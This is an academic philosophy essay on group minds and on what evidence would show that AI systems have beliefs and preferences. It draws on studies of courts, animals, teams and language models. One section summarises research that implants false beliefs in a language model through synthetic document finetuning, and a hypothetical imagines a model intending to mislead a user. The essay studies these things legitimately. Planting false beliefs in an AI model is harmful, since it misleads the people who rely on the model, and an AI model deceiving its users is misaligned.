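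Comparing voting patterns cannot refute the eliminativist, because the resolution and the three votes always occur together. But a defender of group attitudes could imagine a change in procedure, so that the committee later requires four votes or asks two specialists to decide. If the staff continue to follow the committee's resolutions, "at least three voted yes" no longer makes the difference, while "the committee resolved that the bridge was unsafe" still does. The eliminativist then needs a broader description, perhaps that the procedure in force produced a yes. The case begins to resemble that of the company that refused credit for thirty years, whose employees had no single belief or vote in common.

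But a broader description need not describe a mental state. The staff may simply be responding to an official decision, as drivers respond to a traffic light. Drivers stop at a red light whatever is happening in its circuits, but that is no reason to think the light wants them to stop. A state can therefore be multiply realized and make a difference without being an attitude.

Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, makes a related observation about James Woodward's theory of causation, on which, roughly, one feature causes another if we could change the second by intervening on the first. Biological, psychological and social features can all pass this test as easily as physical ones, so when a feature passes, we learn little about what kind of feature it is. Rupert, who objects only to cognitive states of groups, can accept that the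 resolution closed the bridge.

Showing that a group-level state is an attitude thus takes more than showing that it is a cause; it requires evidence about what else the state does. Ludwig requires that the group itself have states that represent things and aim at goals. If the committee really believes that the bridge is unsafe, this belief should combine with its other attitudes. Together with the aim of preventing accidents, it should lead the committee to have the bridge closed. If the committee also believes that six other bridges have the same design, these attitudes should lead it to inspect those as well, or to explain why it need not. Rupert notes that the states cognitive scientists attribute to people normally interact with many other cognitive states. He therefore thinks that finding a few of a belief's causes and effects in a group state does little to show that the state is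 a belief.

A belief should also be sensitive to evidence. The committee should withdraw its resolution if new measurements show that the steel is sound, but not because a contractor offers to pay for a new office. The court with a strategic voter fails this test, although its finding about causation made a difference to the verdict.

Finally, the committee should be able to use the same belief in many decisions, including some that nobody had in mind during the vote. A resolution that only closes the bridge works much like a fire alarm. It is more plausibly a belief if it also affects the repair budget, the route of a marathon and the city's advice to hauliers. An intermediate variable that links many kinds of information with many decisions would be evidence of such use, though a price can also link them.

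Rupert sketches an argument that would make it pointless to look for group intentions in this way, at least in typical groups. It assumes that an agent performs every intentional action by performing some *basic action*, which the agent does not perform by performing another intentional action. A typical group does everything through the basic actions of its members and has none of its own, so the argument concludes that it never acts intentionally. A defender of group agents would probably deny that a group needs basic actions of its own to act intentionally. List's definition requires only that an agent act on its goals and representations, and he does not say that it must have its own motor system. The argument would also not cover Rupert's own example of a company that acts through an automated factory.

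An individualist can ask who connects the committee's resolution with the budget or the marathon. If Ann remembers the resolution and points out that it affects the route, her memory and reasoning seem to explain the connection. The method used for the closure can also help here. If the connections disappear when Ann leaves, her own beliefs are the better explanation. But if all five engineers retire and their successors keep applying the judgment to new questions and correcting it when new measurements arrive, Ann's memory did not make the difference. An eliminativist could still cite the minutes and whoever reads them, but she would also have to explain why such different people, using different procedures, continue to treat the judgment as a belief ought to be treated.

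## What studies of courts, foraging animals and teams show

List and Pettit wrote in *Group Agency* that they were not offering a fully worked-out social-scientific theory with empirical tests. Since then, philosophers on both sides have relied heavily on invented committees, and the few relevant studies of real groups test different claims. One examines whether judges treat the US Supreme Court as having a mind of its own. Others test whether animals that feed together solve a problem as a group, and whether some teams do better than others at tasks of every kind.

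The Supreme Court study is *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency*, an undated manuscript by Daniel Chen, Brian Flanagan, N. Mbau and K. Silver. They have submitted it for publication, but it does not seem to have appeared yet. They used GPT-5, so they must have finished it in or after August 2025. Flanagan had already argued that voting results do not show that groups have irreducible attitudes. The new study looks for evidence in how later judges cite the Court's decisions.

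### Reasons with and without a majority

In *Tidewater*, the 1949 case in which Justice Frankfurter complained about "conflicting minorities", the Court upheld a law that let residents of the District of Columbia sue citizens of the states in federal court. Five of the nine justices thought the law was valid, but they disagreed about why.

| | Three justices | Two justices | Four justices | Majority |
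|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did Congress's power over the District authorise the law? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Does the District count as a state for this purpose? | No | Yes | No | No |
| Is the law valid? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

This is a discursive dilemma, because a majority accepted the conclusion while a majority rejected each ground for it. When no opinion has a majority, lawyers call the one with the most support on the winning side the *plurality* opinion. An opinion that reaches the same result for other reasons is a *concurrence*.

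Chen and colleagues reason that if the Court is a rational agent, it must have had a reason for its conclusion, and later judges should credit it with one. That reason is most likely the plurality's, because the plurality announces the Court's decision and Pettit holds that a group's spokespersons have the authority to settle what the group thinks. Later judges should then treat the plurality's premise as at least as authoritative as the conclusion. But if the Court's views are only those that a majority of its members share, the conclusion should carry more weight than either premise.

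Legal scholars had already found that such cases make confusing precedents, but this may be only because the questions that divide the justices in this way are hard to apply to later cases. Chen and colleagues therefore compare holdings (points of law for which later courts cite a case) from the same decision. The comparison also avoids Moen's worry about strategic voting, since later judges take the published opinions at face value whatever the justices privately believed.

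### Fourteen decisions

The comparison needs decisions in which a majority agreed on some legal point but not on the premises behind it. Chen and colleagues began with 146 discursive dilemmas from 1946 to 2010, which Matthew Hitt had catalogued in his doctoral dissertation. They read them all and found five suitable. They then used OpenAI's o3 model to search public databases of Supreme Court opinions. The search produced 24 candidates, which they checked by hand, keeping 15. Four of these were among the original five, making 16 in total. The search missed one of the original five, and may have missed other suitable cases.

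Chen and colleagues dropped two recent decisions because CourtListener, the public database they used, did not yet include the later cases citing them. For the other 14, GPT-5 classified each reference to a holding as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers excluded the neutral references and gave each holding an average score, which rises as positive references outnumber negative ones. They then subtracted the score of each premise from the score of the majority's holding in the same case.

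| Majority's holding compared with | Plurality's premise | Concurrence's premise |
|---|---|---|
| Median difference | 0.034 | 0.030 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.000 to 0.055 | 0.007 to 0.141 |
| Cases where the majority's holding scored higher | 9 | 11 |
| Cases where it scored lower | 3 | 2 |
| Ties | 2 | 1 |
| One-sided p-value, adjusted for two tests | about 0.04 | about 0.02 |

The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this favourable to the majority's holdings if there were no difference. Both results are statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level, and both are in the direction Chen and colleagues predicted.

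But the differences are very small. If a positive reference counts as +1 and a negative one as −1, a difference of 0.034 means fewer than two extra positive references in every hundred. The study's key comparison, with the plurality's premise, is also fragile. The test was one-sided, so it covered only a difference in the predicted direction, and a two-sided test would double the p-value to about 0.08. Counting the cases on each side, regardless of the size of the differences, gives a one-sided p-value of 0.07. The largest single difference, in *Shady Grove v. Allstate*, was in the opposite direction to the prediction, with the plurality's premise scoring 0.2 higher than the majority's holding.

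The majority's holding scored higher than both premises in seven of the 14 cases. If all three were equally authoritative and chance alone decided which scored highest, the majority's holding would come first about a third of the time, ignoring ties. It would then win seven or more of the 14 cases about 15 per cent of the time, so the result weakly supports the prediction.

The small sample would also have weakened the opposite result. Chen and colleagues take belief in group minds to predict *no difference* between the holdings. With only 14 cases, failing to find a difference would have been poor evidence that there was none. To support the prediction, a study would need enough cases to rule out all but trivial differences.

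### Other explanations of the gap

Chen and colleagues say that the holdings they compare differ systematically only in how many justices supported them, but the majority's holding also claims less than either premise, because it follows from each. A later judge who thinks the District of Columbia counts as a state should accept that its residents can sue in federal court, and a judge who thinks it is not a state could still accept this on other grounds. We should therefore expect the majority's holding to meet less disagreement than the premises, even if later judges ignored how the justices voted.

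The judges may also have been following a rule. Rich and Knowlton (2025), in *Courts as Multivocal Group Agents*, describe the "narrowest grounds" doctrine, which American courts use to draw a precedent from a decision with no majority opinion. They imagine nine judges deciding whether a statute requires the government to increase hospital funding. Four say it does for hospitals that serve large populations, two say it does for all hospitals, and three say it does not. The narrower rule becomes the precedent because the two judges who would fund all hospitals also support funding the large ones. An American judge who applies this doctrine will treat a point with majority support as binding and feel freer to reject the reasons behind it. If the judges were doing this, the citations show that they follow the doctrine, which both sides can accept.

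The rule varies between countries. In the United States, according to Rich and Knowlton, the conventional view is that only opinions supporting the outcome can contribute to the precedent. In Canada, judges who disagree about the outcome can apparently set a precedent on an issue if they form a majority on it. Canadian courts even cite *Tutton*, a 1989 criminal case in which the six participating judges split evenly on the result. So we need to know the legal system's rules as well as the judges' opinions to say what a court has established.

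Repeating the citation study in Canada would be useful. If Canadian judges gave more weight than American judges to points that had a majority only because dissenting judges supported them, that would be good evidence that the rule explains the pattern. An individualist would say that each judge had learned the rule and chosen to follow it. A defender of group attitudes might answer that the rule belongs to the court and outlasts the judges who adopted it, but would still have to show that the rule is part of a mind.

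Chen and colleagues do not report checking GPT-5's classifications against the judgment of human lawyers. The model may have learned from its training data which parts of a famous decision are binding law and classified ambiguous passages to match, which could create a difference where none exists. Random mistakes would tend to hide a real difference instead. The materials are public, so lawyers could check a sample. The scoring also ignores how often judges rely on a holding, so a premise with ten positive references and no negative ones scores as well as a majority holding with a thousand.

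### Which view of group minds the Court could test

List and Pettit could object that the Supreme Court does not decide cases like the court in their liability example, where the votes on the premises decide the ruling. A court that did this in *Tidewater* would have struck the law down, because a majority rejected each premise. The Supreme Court instead followed the majority on the outcome and left its reasons in conflict. Pettit counts a group as an agent only if it collectivises reason, and in these 14 cases the Court did not. He could say that it therefore fell short of being an agent in those cases, and that later judges were right not to attribute to it a reason it did not have.

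A closer test would use a court that votes on the premises and is bound by the result. Researchers could ask whether later judges follow a ruling that most of the court's members opposed. They probably would, and this would count against the view that a court's attitude is always that of most of its judges. It would be no problem for Rupert, who already explains such rulings by the judges' votes and their reasons for accepting the procedure. It would also have been no problem for him if Chen and colleagues had found that later judges gave the plurality's premises equal weight, because a critic could have said that those judges followed a rule of treating the plurality as the Court's voice.

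Rich and Knowlton start from much the same feature of courts but draw a different conclusion. In their view, a court communicates on two levels. Its verdict settles the dispute between the parties, while any majority views on the separate issues guide later courts. Because both survive, a court does not have to choose between them, whereas a city council must either close a road or leave it open. They admit that a court which grants a remedy while denying every ground for it is still, on one reading, irrational. But they think courts are probably unusual group agents that preserve their members' separate voices. If so, the Court may have attitudes even though later judges distinguish the majority's conclusion from a minority's premises.

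The citation study measures how judges describe the Court. It bears on whether legal practice attributes a rational set of attitudes to the Court, but it does not directly test whether such attitudes would explain the Court's decisions. People could treat a court as a single mind for convenience, or refuse to out of respect for majority rule, whatever best explains its conduct.

In *Precedent and Bargaining on the U.S. Supreme Court*, Cape and Kastellec (2026) compare three theories about who controls the content of the Court's opinions: the justice in the ideological middle of the whole Court, the justice in the middle of the majority coalition, or the justice who writes the opinion. They test the theories on the Court's negative treatment of its own precedents, by measuring the ideological distance between the Court that set a precedent and the Court that later treated it. They measure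 that distance differently for each theory.

All three theories use the justices to locate the Court's position, so an individualist could accept any of them. But the comparison does not include a theory on which the Court has commitments of its own, so it cannot show that such a theory would do worse. Researchers could test one by checking whether the Court's earlier commitments predict its decisions after the justices who made them have left, controlling for the present justices' ideology and respect for precedent. A positive result would be interesting but not conclusive, because no group attitude could improve on a complete description of the justices.

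### Animals at two feeding sites

Goldstone and Gureckis discuss foraging animals, which often spread out across several sites nearly in proportion to the food at each. If 80 per cent of the food is at one site and 20 per cent at another, about 80 per cent of the animals go to the first. As Rupert presents their reading, the population as a whole is solving the problem of how to consume a resource efficiently. The obvious candidate for a cognitive state of the group is the way its members are distributed in space.

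Rupert replies that the animals' own strategies explain the distribution. A single great tit divides its visits between sites in proportion to the food it has found at each. If a hundred such birds are released, he says, the group pattern follows "by simple aggregation". Similar results hold for various other birds, fish and rodents.

If 100 birds choose independently and each is at the richer site 80 per cent of the time, the average number there is 100 × 0.8 = 80. The standard deviation is √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4, so an observer would usually count between 72 and 88 birds there. The group looks well organised even though no bird takes any notice of the others.

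The same pattern would arise if each bird went wherever it could currently get the most to eat. Suppose two sites supply 80 and 20 grams of seed an hour, and 100 birds are split evenly between them. Each bird at the first site gets 1.6 grams an hour, and each bird at the second gets 0.4. Birds will keep moving to the first site until it has 80 of them, when every bird gets one gram an hour. No bird divides its own time 80 to 20. We could tell the two strategies apart by watching a bird on its own, because a bird using this second strategy would stay at the richer site. Rupert's evidence about individual great tits is therefore the right kind for his explanation.

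Both explanations mention only individual birds, their food and, in the second, the effect of crowding. But a group-level fact, that the birds are spread in proportion to the food, helps to explain why the food gets eaten efficiently, whichever strategy the birds used. Rupert accepts this, although he also writes that the group state "plays no causal-explanatory role". He presumably means that it plays no *cognitive* role beyond that of the birds' own perception and decisions.

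The foraging studies thus bear on whether a group needs a cognitive state of its own to behave in ways that look intelligent. They are less relevant to List and Pettit, who would have no reason to count a flock as an agent merely because it spreads out efficiently. A result would support group cognition better if the strategies of individual birds, including their responses to one another, could not explain it. For example, flocks might adjust quickly to changes in the food supply even though lone birds showed no tendency that could produce the pattern. Researchers would then look for an interaction between the birds that explained it, and Rupert's reply would be in doubt only if they found none. Even then, a distribution that only matched birds to food would be a poor candidate for a belief.

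### Teams that do well at many tasks

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists describe this pattern with a general factor of intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Anita Woolley and colleagues looked for a similar factor in teams. They had 699 people work in groups of two to five on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating over limited resources.

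Teams that did well on one task tended to do well on others. In the first of two studies, with 40 teams of three, a single factor accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in scores. The teams then played draughts against a computer. Their success correlated more strongly with their score on this factor (0.52) than with their members' average intelligence (0.18). Across both studies, the factor was only weakly related to the average or highest individual intelligence in the team. It was more closely related to how well members read other people's emotions and how evenly they shared the conversation.

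We can express the question as an equation:

*performance on a new task = a + b₁ × members' average ability + b₂ × the team's score on earlier tasks*

If b₂ is above zero, the team's earlier score improves on a prediction from its members' average ability alone. If b₂ is close to zero, the earlier score adds nothing.

Later studies reached conflicting conclusions. In *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, Christoph Riedl and colleagues (2021) combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They found a general factor that predicted performance on further tasks, and concluded that the way a group collaborated mattered more to this factor than the members' skill did. But in *Smart groups of smart people*, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017) found across three studies with 312 people that individual intelligence accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between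 groups. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson (2017) reanalysed earlier data in *The structure of group task performance* and questioned whether there was good evidence for a general factor.

Part of the disagreement is about measurement. If a short test measures members' intelligence badly, the team's earlier score may improve the prediction only because it contains better information about the same people. The score may also reflect abilities that an intelligence test leaves out, such as knowing when to let somebody else speak. Reassigning people to new teams helps to test these explanations. If a high score follows certain people from team to team, it probably reflects something about them, but if it disappears when they separate, it depends on how those particular people work together.

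The second result counts against predicting a team's performance from its members' separate test scores, but not against Rupert and Ludwig, whose explanations include communication and other interactions. *Talk isn't Always Cheap*, a working paper on committees and boards, explains group decisions in this way. It uses a computer model in which individuals revise their opinions because they respect one another's expertise or want one another's approval. Whether discussion helps depends on who influences whom. Under some conditions the group does better than even its best member, although the model attributes opinions only to individuals.

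Ability also differs from belief. Two teams could have the same collective intelligence score and hold opposite views about which design to build. Knowing that a team solves problems well may help us predict that it will find a workable design, but not which design it will choose or whether it will stand by its choice next month. To find out whether the team's belief explained anything, researchers would have to measure the team's conclusion separately from its ability and see whether that conclusion guided its later decisions as members came and went.

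## What would show that an AI system's attitudes do explanatory work

List (2021) draws a parallel between organisations and AI systems, since both can be non-human, goal-directed agents that affect the social world. He tentatively defends the view that AI systems, like companies, might under certain conditions be morally responsible for what they do. His functionalist definition of an agent can apply to either. But Rupert's argument from parsimony affects them differently, because a company consists of people who already have beliefs.

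### What competes with a model's beliefs

A language model turns a question into lists of numbers, transforms them through many layers of calculation, and produces a probability for each possible next word or part of a word. If a cook asks how hot the oven should be for a cake and the model outputs 350°F, we could explain the answer by saying that the model believes this is the right temperature. A rival explanation describes only the calculation.

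Rupert objects to attributing an intention to Microsoft because the employees' cognitive states already explain Sally's job offer. The rival explanation of an AI model's behaviour describes calculations without cognitive states, so a belief of the model would not duplicate anything in it. The question is therefore whether psychology applies to the model at all, and Rupert does not use parsimony to settle that question about people. This is an inference from premises he developed for groups, and it does not show that any model has beliefs. Anyone who thinks a model has beliefs still has to find patterns in its behaviour that we can describe naturally in terms of beliefs, and otherwise only with a long, miscellaneous list of calculations.

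Rupert also relies on the evidence each of us has of our own mind. A model can generate the sentence "I have beliefs", but it learned to write about beliefs from people's writing, and it can just as easily generate claims about experiences it never had. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) gave AI agents invented biographies before a number-guessing game, and one agent justified its guess by citing its experience of corralling cattle.

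One rival explanation appeals to the attitudes of the people who wrote the model's training text. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, discuss the view that language models, like photocopiers, transmit information but cannot create new content. They first defend this view by arguing that even new text may inherit its meaning from human text, then argue that cases in which models use new names for new things challenge it. If bakers' beliefs fully explained the model's answer about the temperature for baking cakes, parsimony would count against also attributing a belief to the model. This explanation is less convincing when the model uses the temperature in a task that no baker wrote about.

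Suppose that ten copies of a model write a computer program together by exchanging messages. If each copy has beliefs and intentions, Rupert can object to a further intention of the whole system as he objects to Microsoft's. If the copies have none, the system's intention would not duplicate anything, so parsimony is a weaker objection to a collective mind. The system would still need to meet the other requirements for having a mind, such as the lasting, integrated set of mechanisms that Rupert requires.

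### Goals against reflexes

One way to test for goals is to see whether they predict behaviour better than a description without them. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two hypotheses about a system. A *device* follows a rule that connects inputs directly to outputs. An *agent* does whatever best serves some goal, apart from occasional mistakes. They treat the hypotheses as equally likely at first and apply Bayes' rule:

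*P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]*

The test used a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, and each possible goal was to reach one of the balloons. A device's next move depended only on its last move and on what was in front of it. That gives 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, possible rules for a device. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability each hypothesis assigned to the triangle's moves, so a lower score is better.

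| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 were enough | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Headed for one balloon, then switched to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The triangle that went straight to its balloon scores 6.85 lower as an agent than as a device, which makes it about 940 times as likely to be an agent. Even the triangle that took nearly twice as many steps as it needed is more likely to be an agent, because the simple rules would rarely have taken it to such an awkward place.

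These results depend on which agents and devices the researchers consider. If they had not allowed agents to change goals, the agent's score for the triangle that switched balloons would have been 92.1, and the device would have won. For the random moves, the method gives the device a 92 per cent probability, although treating every move as equally likely would have scored 138.6 and beaten both hypotheses. A win for the agent shows only that it predicts better than the rivals in the comparison, so a critic could still propose a device with a better memory.

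If any computer program counts as a device, then some device can work out what an agent would do and do it. Orseau and colleagues point out that describing an agent as a device then adds at most the length of this program to the description. They suggest penalising slow programs to reduce this problem. It matters for language models because a full description of a model's calculation always predicts its behaviour, so a description in terms of attitudes can only be better by being simpler or faster to use. Orseau and colleagues give the example of a network that plays the board game Go without looking ahead. We could describe it by a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, or just say that it wants to win.

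Another test is to change what the system's actions achieve. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its definition of agency on earlier work by Kenton and colleagues, who describe agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if they were aware that their decisions influenced the world in a different way. An experimenter could reverse the triangle's controls and let it find out. If the triangle were an agent, it would start pressing "down" to go up, whereas a simple reflex would keep sending it the wrong way. An ordinary thermostat would fail this test because, if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would keep switching the cooler on as the room got colder. A system that passes has more than fixed reflexes, though a critic could say that it only calculates consequences and does not want any of them.

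Interpretationists would be less ready to accept this distinction. They hold, roughly, that a system has whatever beliefs and desires make the best sense of its behaviour. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman take this approach to what ChatGPT wants. If it is right, having desires largely consists in being predictable in this way, so good predictions are more than a sign of desires. But an interpreter may still have to choose between different sets of desires. A wish to help the user and a wish to produce likely text would often lead to the same answer. They can lead to different answers when, for example, a user asks for help with an essay full of mistakes, since the most likely continuation may contain more mistakes.

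In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) examine both internal representations and dispositions to act, and argue that language models meet key conditions of several philosophical theories of representation. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) recommend looking inside the model because they doubt that behaviour alone will reveal stable beliefs. One reason they gave was that language models did not make long-term plans. Models that use tools to carry out long tasks now give an interpreter much more behaviour to interpret, but this helps only if the behaviour is consistent.

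### Do language models have stable preferences?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of them. They put each pair in both orders, so that a habit of picking the first option would not look like a preference. They then gave each outcome an average value μ and a variance σ² that allows for inconsistent answers, so that

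*P(model chooses x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]*

where Φ turns a number into a probability and gives one half when the averages are equal. If the values fit the choices well, a single ranking with some noise can describe the model's preferences.

The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random choices would produce cycles in 25 per cent of triples. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option they had assigned the highest value more than 60 per cent of the time.

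*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the choice experiment with seven newer models and four topics. The fitted values predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices held back for testing, and at least 88.9 per cent for every model and topic. This is strong evidence that the models do not answer at random. But as the paper's title indicates, such preferences can fail to act as incentives. A model might rank outcomes consistently without working harder for those it ranks highly.

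*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested whether a single ranking with random noise could explain the remaining inconsistencies in models' preferences. It could not for any of the models or sets of choices tested, even when the wording and the order of the options were kept fixed.

To see how this is compatible with so few cycles, suppose a model uses different rankings on different occasions. Six times in ten it ranks A above B above C, twice it ranks B above C above A, and twice it ranks C above A above B. It will choose A over B 80 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time, but A over C only 60 per cent of the time. These majorities contain no cycle, but a model with one ranking and independent noise would choose A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. A committee of ten with three factions could produce the same figures. Such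 a model would raise the question of group minds on a small scale, because we would have to ask whether it has one set of preferences or several.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that tests of whether models choose like rational consumers give results that depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject. It recommends using the tests to diagnose a trained system, not as evidence that the system has a stable utility function. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) found that models are inconsistent when they use a person's own description to judge what that person would prefer. The study does not directly measure what the models themselves want, but it is a further reason not to rely on a single set of answers.

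Researchers disagree about what counts as testing preferences through conduct. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compared a model's answers to plain questions with its answers when the researchers changed the framing or added context. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) objects that this did not test revealed preferences, which people normally show by what they do. It studies choices between real tasks instead. It also cites recent work that found only moderate coherence in models' revealed preferences, and other work in which models' behaviour often differed from the values they reported.

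But some recent evidence supports Mazeika and colleagues. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models' choices depended on the economic content of their options and not on irrelevant features. The researchers also trained an open model to have particular attitudes to risk, and its choices closely matched their targets. So stability may depend on the kind of preference as well as on the test.

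Even a perfectly stable ranking might not be the model's own preference. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' rankings become more alike as the models get larger, and suggest that overlapping training texts are the reason. A critic could say that the ranking summarises what many writers prefer, which would make it an aggregate attitude in List's sense rather than a single subject's attitude. The origin of the ranking does not settle this, since people also acquire preferences from others. It matters more whether the ranking guides the model's behaviour when nobody is asking it to compare outcomes, which is why the gap between preferences and incentives is important.

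### Implanting a belief

Researchers can do something with a model that nobody can do with a company. They can give it a false belief, or something like one, and see what else changes. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to make an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, believe 24 false claims, ranging from plausible news to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They compared three methods:

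- *Prompting:* They put a persuasive statement of the claim in the model's instructions.
- *Direct editing:* They changed the parts of the network associated with particular facts.
- *Synthetic document finetuning:* They trained the model further on 40,000 generated documents, such as articles and textbooks, that treated the claim as true, mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

One of the false claims was that cakes bake best at 450°F rather than 350°F. Slocum and colleagues asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate what a bakery spends on equipment maintenance. Prompting and document training both led to answers that fitted the false claims, though often not when a claim was absurd. Direct editing often changed one consequence of a claim but not others.

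The researchers then challenged the models, either by telling them that their training had included something false and that they should reason from first principles, or by having another model argue against the claim over four turns. Models that had learned the claim from their instructions often gave it up. Models trained on documents mostly kept it, and some tried to convince their opponent. In a separate test of a reasoning model on six claims, longer reasoning made almost no difference.

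Sylvan draws a similar contrast about judges, who may accept something for their work without believing it. A prompted model used the false temperature in its tasks but dropped it when challenged, as a judge might drop the court's official view at home. A test that looked only at the smart oven would have missed this difference. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a way to make prompting work better by training a model once on many claims, so that it learns to treat any claim in a special part of its prompt as a fact. On some tests this worked almost as well as training the model separately on each claim, but on others it fell short.

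When document training works, the same false claim affects the model's recipes, safety advice and budgets, which is strong evidence that the model isn't merely repeating a sentence. A critic can reply that the training changed many separate associations at once. Slocum and colleagues found that the variety of the documents was a key reason the claims carried over to new contexts, which fits this reply as well as it fits a single belief. One test would be to change a small part of the trained network and see whether the recipes, safety advice and budgets all change together. If they do, that would be better evidence of one state with many effects.

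Some of the implanted claims also had inconsistent effects. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to find the errors in a text. We might say that the model half believes the law, or that different questions trigger different responses and attributing a belief to the model explains neither response.

### Reading beliefs from the inside

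A *probe* is a small statistical model that takes a language model's internal numbers and tries to work out from them something about the text, such as whether the language model represents a sentence as true. Herrmann and Levinstein set four standards for counting what a probe finds as belief-like, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy:* It is mostly right about things we would expect the model to know.
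- *Coherence:* It treats equivalent sentences alike and respects logic, so that it does not mark both a sentence and its negation as true.
- *Uniformity:* It works in the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- *Use:* The model relies on it, in the way it would rely on a belief, to decide what to write.

Herrmann and Levinstein show that any one of these criteria can easily mislead us. Earlier researchers had trained probes that could tell true sentences from false ones with high accuracy, but their sentences contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on one set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. Coherence alone does not identify beliefs either, because a representation of what most Westerners believe could also be coherent. They also cite some weak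 evidence against uniformity. The pattern that marks a sentence as true seems to differ between positive and negative statements about cities.

The results of Slocum and colleagues illustrate the same danger. Standard probes usually classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false, even when the claims came only from the prompt. But models gave up the prompted claims under pressure. In a stricter test on a smaller model, the researchers looked for any simple pattern that separated implanted falsehoods from truths. They found one for most of the claims, but not for the most plausible claims learned from documents. They warn that such a pattern need not mean the model disbelieves the claims, because the probe might be detecting something odd about the generated documents.

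The standard of use is the most relevant to whether an AI system's attitudes do explanatory work. Researchers test it by changing a representation inside the model to see whether the output changes. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to somebody who wants to stay dry. If researchers change its internal marking of "umbrellas keep people dry" from true to false, and the model then recommends a newspaper, the marking affected the advice.

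A representation can steer output without being a belief, though. Herrmann and Levinstein mention that models represent whether a noun is singular or plural. If we change this representation from plural to singular for the word "people", the model should become more likely to write "is" after it and less likely to write "are". Nobody would call this representation a belief. We have good evidence that it helps explain the output because its role is so narrow that we know exactly what changing it should do. A belief is harder to test because it could affect almost anything, depending on what else the model represents and what it is trying to do. Herrmann and Levinstein say that we do not yet understand a model's overall procedure well enough to test whether it uses a representation across many tasks.

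David Chalmers proposes a more ambitious way to study attitudes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). His *thought logging* system would use facts about an AI system's calculations, and perhaps its surroundings, to list its beliefs, desires and other attitudes as they change. An extended version would also record the mechanism responsible for each attitude. Chalmers considers this research programme very difficult, but points out that we have only a piecemeal version for people, based largely on behaviour.

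A thought log would help with the circularity in Moen's account of honest voting, where we infer what a judge cared about from the vote we are trying to explain. If the log recorded, before a model wrote anything, that it intended to mislead a user, we could compare that entry with what it then wrote. But any mistake in the logging method would carry over into the log. If the method detected what most people believe, for example, it would produce a convincing list of beliefs that might not be the model's.

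### Information that no single agent carries

When several AI agents perform better together than one does alone, researchers often say that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues that such claims need a quantitative test, and uses Riedl's experiment as an example. In the experiment, ten agents each guess a whole number, and the guesses have to add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate and do not know the group's size. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all respond in the same way, the total swings back and forth, so they have to respond differently from one another.

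Riedl measures how far the group's present state predicts its future beyond what the agents predict one at a time. Let *V* be the group's error, the difference between the total and the target, and let *Xₖ* be agent *k*'s guess, adjusted for its equal share of the target. One of his measures is

*S = I(Vₜ ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ ; Vₜ₊₁)*

where *I* is *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A positive *S* means that the present error predicts the next error better than the sum of what each guess predicts separately.

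Two coin tosses show how this can happen. Suppose someone wins a prize if the coins match. Seeing only one of the coins, whichever it is, gives us no information about whether she wins, but if we see both, we know. Information theorists call this kind of information *synergy*.

Riedl ran 200 games in each of three conditions, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The agents received only the rules in the first condition, the rules and an invented personality in the second, and in the third also an instruction to think about what the others might do. The measure of synergy was statistically significant in only about 3.5 per cent of individual games, fewer than the 5 per cent expected by chance. But a test that combined all the games was highly significant. The corrected scores were also significantly above zero in each condition, although the evidence was weaker (p = 0.02) for the agents told to think about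 the others. The games as a whole therefore provide evidence of synergy, but we cannot confidently identify which groups had it.

Telling the agents to think about others changed how they coordinated. The present guesses of three agents, taken together, predicted the group's next error better than chance only when the agents had this instruction. But three agents' guesses predicted it no better than those of the best pair among them, so the order in these groups came from agents aligning in pairs. Success rates did not differ significantly between conditions. Groups were more likely to succeed when they had both synergy and overlapping information, but neither alone predicted success. Riedl found similar patterns with three other capable models, while a small model mostly failed to coordinate.

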